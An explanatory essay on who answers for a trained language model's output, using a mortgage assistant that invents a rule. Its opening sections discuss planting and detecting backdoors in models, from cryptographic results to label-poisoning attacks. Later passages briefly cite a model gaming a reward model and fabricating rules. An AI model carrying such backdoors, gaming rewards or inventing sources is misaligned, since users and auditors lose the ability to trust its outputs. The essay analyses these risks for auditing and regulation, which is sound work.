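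Nobody has proved the assumptions, but cryptographers rely on similar ones to protect payments and messages. If they hold, no better auditing method will get around the result. The stronger version does not cover language models trained in the usual way, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open how far it extends to other popular training methods. They still conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer must accept the risk of a backdoor.

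The theorem is about dishonest trainers. The trainer deliberately designs the model so that finding the backdoor without a secret key would require solving a problem believed to be intractable. Gradient descent uses no key, and nothing about it favors such a design. Features that form without anyone designing them may still be very hard to find, but the theorem is not evidence that they are, and researchers have already found many of them.

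A person also decided on the backdoor, and it serves that person's purpose, which Kelly thinks is not true of a language model's outputs. A complete record would include that decision and the key, so the limitation is contingent by the complete-record test. This does little to help the bank, because a dishonest trainer would never hand over such a record.

Some deliberate backdoors are easier to uncover. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. The model must learn from those examples which inputs trigger the backdoor, so a defender can learn this too by running the same training on as many labelled examples as the attacker used. If the attacker's model misclassifies at most 5 per cent of the inputs that should trigger the backdoor and at most 5 per cent of those that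 shouldn't, the defender's copy will normally be about as accurate. The attacker can't avoid this by choosing a more complicated trigger, because the model couldn't learn a trigger that was too complicated for the defender to learn.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and found no backdoor that both worked and resisted reconstruction. However, the result assumes that the defender already has examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, so it helps someone who has caught an attack and wants to stop similar ones. An auditor who does not know whether a backdoor exists has no such examples.

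### Whether a verified training record would help

If examining the finished model is not enough, the bank might ask for proof of how the company trained it. An exact replay of the training, like those Open-1B allows, would expose a backdoor added afterward.

A replay would not expose the backdoor in the stronger version of the theorem. There the company follows the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers, so a replay using the same numbers would produce the same backdoor and confirm that every step was correct. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the numbers would have to come from somewhere the company does not control. The bank could supply them, the company could prove that it drew them fairly, or several organisations could generate them together, in which case one honest participant would be enough.

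With that addition, a verified record could settle whether a company that only rents out computing power had cheated. It would be much less help to a bank that also relies on the company's expertise, because the company then chooses the data and the training method, and it could make those choices dishonestly even if the record of them were accurate. Goldwasser and colleagues consider this problem considerably harder and leave it for later work.

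They also consider disabling a backdoor without finding it. One method adds random noise to each input, which may disrupt the small changes that trigger the backdoor. But the bank would have to know roughly how large those changes were, and a company that expected the noise could plan for larger ones. Further training is also unreliable, since some of their backdoors survive it.

### From a tendency to a single answer

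Even a completely successful audit of the mortgage assistant would mostly produce findings about its tendencies. These findings explain more about a particular answer when the tendency is strong and specific. Knowing that a model adds chocolate to recipes to get a higher score from a reward model gives an auditor a good explanation for chocolate in a soup recipe, but knowing that the assistant sometimes invents rules explains much less about rule 7.4.

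Suppose an audit finds that the assistant invents a rule in 30 per cent of answers to questions like the customer's when it has the instruction to cite one, and in 1 per cent when it does not. If the instruction never prevents an invention that would otherwise have happened, it is responsible for 29 of every 30 invented rules:

(0.30 − 0.01) ÷ 0.30 ≈ 97 per cent

The investigator could then say that the instruction very probably made the difference in this case too, even if the bank had lost the log and she could not replay the conversation. She still could not say why the number was 7.4. If the two rates were 3 per cent and 2 per cent, the same calculation would put that probability at only 33 per cent. The instruction would then probably not be the reason for the customer's invented rule, even though the audit had measured the assistant's tendency accurately.

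## Holding someone answerable without a specification for every part

The customer may never learn why the number was 7.4, and he may not need to. If the bank compensates him and can defend its decision to use the assistant, it has answered for the advice without tracing it to a choice about the model's parameters. Aviation regulators have had to decide whether this kind of accountability is enough, because their software rules traditionally require developers to trace each part of the code to a requirement, and training a model removes that link.

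### How aviation handles parts that nobody specified

DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, requires developers to document links from system requirements to high-level software requirements, from those to low-level requirements, and from low-level requirements to source code and tests (Jama Software, *Live Traceability for Airborne Systems Development*). According to *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023), these links let certifiers check that the code meets every requirement and contains nothing extra.

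A requirement to warn the pilot when fuel falls below a certain level leads easily to a line of code, but a requirement to recognise a runway in mist does not, because nobody can list the pixel patterns that make up a runway. Aravantinos and Diehl (2018), in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, point out that developers typically can't break down the tasks that need neural networks into low-level requirements. Developers often turn to training because they could not have written a specification, so gradient descent is not the only reason it is missing.

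Developers of conventional software also check that their tests run every part of the code, because a part that no test reaches may have no requirement behind it. This check doesn't work for neural networks, according to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. Every input uses all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100 per cent coverage.

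The engineers writing a new standard for these systems agree with Kelly about what is missing. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, describes a trained model's low-level design as "not directly traceable to functional needs". The committee therefore asks for other evidence.

The EU's aviation regulator, EASA, calls this approach "learning assurance". Its March 2024 guidance defines this as planned, systematic work to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, so that the trained component meets its requirements and copes with new and disturbed inputs. The table compares this evidence with the evidence for conventional software.

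| What the certifier wants to know | Conventional software | Trained component |
|---|---|---|
| What should it do? | Requirements detailed enough for a programmer to follow | Requirements for the component as a whole, and a description of the conditions it must handle |
| Where did this behaviour come from? | A line of code and the requirement behind it | A record of the data and training run that produced this version |
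| Have the tests covered enough? | They cover every requirement and every part of the code | Separate test data represent the conditions of use, with an estimate of how far performance could fall short |
| Could it do something unintended? | Reviewers look for code with no requirement | Developers test it with noise and unusual inputs, and other parts of the system limit the remaining risk |
| Is the approved version the one on the aircraft? | Developers control every version of the program | Developers also show that moving the model to aircraft hardware did not change its behaviour |

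Requirements thus still apply to the whole component, but they stop there. Below that level, the certifier relies on statistics. A simple bound illustrates the reasoning:

P(e − ê > ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²)

Here e is the component's true error rate, ê is its error rate on n test cases, and ε is the margin the certifier allows. With 15,000 test cases and a margin of one percentage point, the right-hand side is about 0.05, so the certifier can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is at most one point above the measured one. This holds only if the test cases are an independent random sample of the conditions in which people will use the component. The calculation is worthless if those conditions are described carelessly.

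Statistics of this kind cannot rule out very rare failures. For large aircraft, regulators generally want catastrophic failures to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about 3 billion flight hours without such a failure, by the same rule that applied to the bank's 300 test questions.

Aviation standards rank software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to levels D and E, where it would have little or no effect on safety. In the 2024 guidance, EASA says it will at first reject trained components at levels A and B, because experience is limited and developers lack accepted ways of meeting some of the hardest objectives. The draft SAE and EUROCAE standard also goes no higher than level C.

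The first approvals are cautious too. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The function is level D because the pilot makes the decision. Collins described the network's conditions of use, training data and test results, and then agreed with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on the evidence that would show compliance.

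The FAA worries that the draft standard focuses too much on how developers build a model and too little on how the finished model performs. The toy scoring model that scored official-sounding answers supports this concern. Two runs of the same training produced models that treated an invented rule differently, and only testing the finished models could have shown this.

### Whether aviation's rules cover language models

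So far, aviation safety rules mostly do not cover language models. EASA's 2024 guidance classes them as hybrid AI, a category it leaves for later. The agency's first proposed rules on AI, published in November 2025, cover supervised and unsupervised learning. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* reports that generative systems will follow.

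EASA (2026) released a proposed third version of its guidance in June, adding reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, and took comments until 12 August. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a summary on a personal blog, the proposal also allows ready-made language models under strict limits on how critical their function can be, and EASA treats the declared conditions of use as a "proxy" for traceability. An investigator could then establish that an output occurred within the conditions the developer had planned for, but could not trace it to a requirement.

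The SAE and EUROCAE standard is still a draft. The committee had planned to publish it in June 2026, but the target is now 31 December, according to EUROCAE's *WG-114* working group page. The August 2025 draft covers only supervised learning by models that stay fixed in use. Language models don't fit easily, since developers pretrain them on unlabelled text and often use reinforcement learning afterwards.

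Aviation therefore offers only limited support for the view that good evidence can replace a specification. Regulators will accept such a replacement for narrow functions whose failure would do limited harm, but the mortgage assistant answers open-ended questions, and a customer may act on its answers without anyone else checking them.

Even in aviation, it is unclear who answers for a system that acts alone. Under EASA's 2024 guidance, accountability does not change while a person makes the decisions or can override the system, but EASA expects to reconsider this when the system has full authority. In a paper for a regulators' conference in September, EASA (2026) suggested that authorities ask who remains responsible in such cases.

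### What the AI Act makes companies record

The EU's AI Act does not require a link from each output to a design decision either. Its record-keeping duties apply mainly to high-risk systems and to the developers of general-purpose models such as the one behind the mortgage assistant.

| Duty | What the company records | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic logs for high-risk systems (Article 12) | Events that help people identify risks and major changes and monitor the system in use | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as assessing creditworthiness; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
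| Technical documentation for high-risk systems (Article 11 and Annex IV) | The system's purpose, main design choices and the reasons for them, data, tests and results | The same dates |
| Documentation of general-purpose models (Article 53) | How the developer trained and tested the model, and what companies building on it need to know | 2 August 2025 |

Amendments in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

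Companies must keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, but they normally have to keep the logs for only six months. The logs could therefore be gone by the time the bank's customer needs them, since his interest rate rose two years after he took the loan. Financial regulation may require the bank to keep its records longer. It is also uncertain whether the assistant would count as high-risk. A system that assesses customers' creditworthiness does, but the bank could argue that its assistant only recommends products.

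Annex IV requires a developer to explain its key design choices, the assumptions behind them and what the system is meant to optimise. That covers the decisions Kroll wants people to disclose. The developer must also explain the relevance of "the different parameters", which for a language model it could do only in general terms. The Act does not require a reason for each feature or circuit, so a developer could comply fully without showing that Kelly is wrong.

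Article 86 of the Act also gives people a limited right to an explanation. When a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects them, they can ask about the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A customer whose loan application the bank rejected could use this right to learn how much weight the bank gave the system's assessment, but not how the model computed it.

### Liability without an explanation

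Courts sometimes have to decide who pays before anyone can explain what happened. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, has rules for such cases. It will cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person normally has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

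Under Article 9, once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. American courts already order similar disclosure. Cofone notes that in the nH Predict case, the court ordered the company to produce particular kinds of documents for particular people and did not ask it to publish its source code.

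Article 10 requires a court to presume a defect, a causal link or both if, even after disclosure, the claimant shows that the point is likely but faces excessive difficulty in proving it, especially because of technical or scientific complexity. The directive's preamble gives the example of a causal link that the claimant could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system.

Suppose a language model reads a patient's food diary and adjusts her insulin pump. One night, soon after an update, the pump gives her too much insulin and she is injured. She had also skipped dinner, so the previous version might have made the same mistake. The court orders the manufacturer to disclose its test results. In simulated nights like hers, the updated model gave too much insulin 3 per cent of the time and the old one 1 per cent. If the update never prevented an overdose, the probability that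 it made the difference is:

(0.03 − 0.01) ÷ 0.03 ≈ 67 per cent

No expert can say which internal computation went wrong. In England, where the directive does not apply, a civil court might accept 67 per cent as proof, because the claim need only be more likely than not. German courts normally require much greater certainty, so the patient could lose there without a presumption. The presumption lets a court that accepts her difficulties in proving the case and considers the link likely hold the manufacturer liable without an explanation of what caused the model's behaviour.

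The manufacturer can rebut the presumption. If it kept the patient's diary entry and both versions of the model, it could run the old version on the same entry and show that the pump would have given the same dose. A manufacturer without records couldn't do this. The presumption therefore gives companies a reason to log their systems and make them repeatable, even though the patient can win without tracing the model's output.

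The mortgage customer could not use these rules, because the directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of personal data, but not purely financial loss. He would have to rely on his contract with the bank, national negligence law or financial regulation. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to prove fault in claims involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

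### Whether choosing to deploy a system is enough

A law can make a company pay for something it could not have prevented, but this leaves open whether anyone deserves blame. In a 2004 article on learning machines, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that sometimes nobody does. He held that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about it and have enough control over it. As machines learn from experience, he argued, their makers and operators lose the ability to predict and control them, and it becomes unjust to hold these people responsible. Matthias called this a responsibility gap and thought that society would have to accept it or give up such machines.

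His argument is strongest for machines that keep learning in use, because the machine that causes harm then differs from the one the maker tested. Most language models have fixed parameters in service, so the bank can test the exact model its customers will use. It still cannot predict every answer, but responsibility for harm doesn't usually require a detailed prediction. A driver who speeds past a school cannot know which child he might hit, but he is responsible if he hits one. Similarly, the officer could not have predicted rule 7.4 but could have known that language models invent sources.

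This reply is weaker when the kind of failure is new. If no one had ever seen a language model invent a source, and careful tests had found no sign of it, blaming the officer would be unfair because her decision would have been reasonable. The bank might still have to pay, since customers should not bear the whole risk of its experiment.

Helen Nissenbaum described a different obstacle in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* in 1996. So many people contribute to a computer system that each can blame someone else, which she called the problem of many hands. Her main example was the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Investigators found programming errors, inadequate testing and missing safety devices, among other causes. Nissenbaum also criticised people for treating bugs as inevitable and blaming the computer, and software companies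 for claiming ownership of their products while disclaiming liability for them.

The problem of many hands arises because too many people made decisions, whereas Matthias's gap arises because nobody had enough control. Better records help much more with the problem of many hands, because an audit trail can show who changed the assistant in April and who let her postpone the tests, but it can't retroactively give anyone control over the model.

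Kroll and others reply to Matthias that choosing to deploy a system is enough to make someone responsible for it. In *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), the philosopher Deborah Johnson argues that a responsibility gap is not inevitable, because people decide how to assign responsibility for a technology as it develops. A company that finds a system too unpredictable to answer for can choose not to use it.

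This is convincing when the deployer understands the risks and can refuse, but less so for a small bank that relies on a supplier's assurances, or for a base-model developer that never knew about the mortgage assistant. The Product Liability Directive handles a similar problem by letting an injured person recover the full amount from any of the companies liable for the same damage, which then have to settle among themselves who bears the cost. This protects the victim well, but it does not show which company, if any, did wrong.

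### Paying, deserving blame and giving reasons

Being accountable for an output may mean having to pay for the harm, deserving blame, or being able to give reasons. The table applies these three meanings to the mortgage advice and separates reasons for using the assistant from reasons for believing what it wrote.

| Form of accountability | What it requires | Who could meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | A legal rule that makes someone bear the loss | The bank, possibly along with its suppliers |
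| Blame | Someone who did less than they reasonably should have | The product manager, if she knew the new instruction was risky and postponed the tests anyway |
| Reasons for using the assistant | Evidence that it was good enough for the job | The officer who approved it |
| Reasons for the advice | Evidence that this loan suited this customer | Nobody, unless someone checked the advice |

None of these requires a decision about the model's features or circuits. Liability does not even require a mistake. Blame does require a decision, but that decision can be about testing or supervision.

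Kelly's "accountable source" must be more than liable, because a company can pay without justifying anything. He seems to want reasons for the particular output, and the bank cannot give those for rule 7.4.

A link to a design decision is not sufficient for accountability in Kelly's sense. An investigator could trace the affordability calculator's error to two programmers and their purposes, yet neither could justify counting a bonus five times. The link is not necessary either, since a qualified adviser who checks a recommendation can justify it. Training removes this link, which is useful for finding and fixing faults, but people can still give reasons for an output without it.

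Kelly could answer that the adviser is then the source and the model has merely made a suggestion. That seems right, and it seriously limits what the bank can claim for the assistant. If the bank sends customers thousands of recommendations that nobody has checked, it is liable for all of them, even though it cannot give good reasons for any particular one. But this problem results from how the bank uses the model, not from how training formed the parameters.

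### Medicines that work by unknown mechanisms

Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing how they work. They have used lithium for bipolar disorder for decades, though researchers still debate its mechanism. Chesterman (2020) points out in *Through A Glass, Darkly* that regulators allow such treatments on the market if clinical trials show a net benefit. Patients accept some risk of side effects, and their doctors are supposed to warn them of it.

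People are still held accountable for drugs whose mechanism is unknown. A manufacturer has to defend its trials, and a doctor has to defend her choice of drug for a particular patient. This is good evidence that people can responsibly use something they do not fully understand.

The bank could justify its assistant in a similar way. It might randomly assign 20,000 customers to either the assistant or human advisers. If, after three years, 2 per cent of the assistant's customers had fallen behind on their loans, compared with 3 per cent of the advisers' customers, the bank would have a strong reason to keep the assistant, however little anyone knew about its circuits.

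However, the bank learns less from a trial of a language model than a doctor learns from a trial of a drug, because every tablet contains the same compound, while the assistant writes a new answer for each customer. A rare kind of question may never come up in the trial. Changing a single instruction could also alter the assistant's behaviour, so the April change to the system prompt was a bit like changing a drug's formula after the trial.

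Unlike a tablet, the assistant also makes claims, and the customer may have taken the loan because he believed what it wrote about rule 7.4. That statement was false, even if customers who follow the assistant's advice do better on average. Average results can justify offering the advice, but not the reason the assistant gave for it.

Chesterman contrasts medicine with law, where people are entitled to reasons as well as good results. He describes the case of Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge sentenced to six years in prison after citing his COMPAS risk score. Neither Loomis nor his lawyer could see how the tool had produced the score, because its developer treated the method as a trade secret. Disclosure would have removed that obstacle, but Chesterman also objects that a judge has to assess the individual case, which a forecast based on other people does not do, however accurate it is.

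Mortgage advice has something in common with both. A customer choosing between loans mainly wants one he can afford, so evidence of good results may be enough if he also knows the risks. But if the bank turns him down, he can reasonably ask what counted against him. He could not learn that from a trial average, so someone at the bank would have to look at his accounts and give a reason he could dispute.
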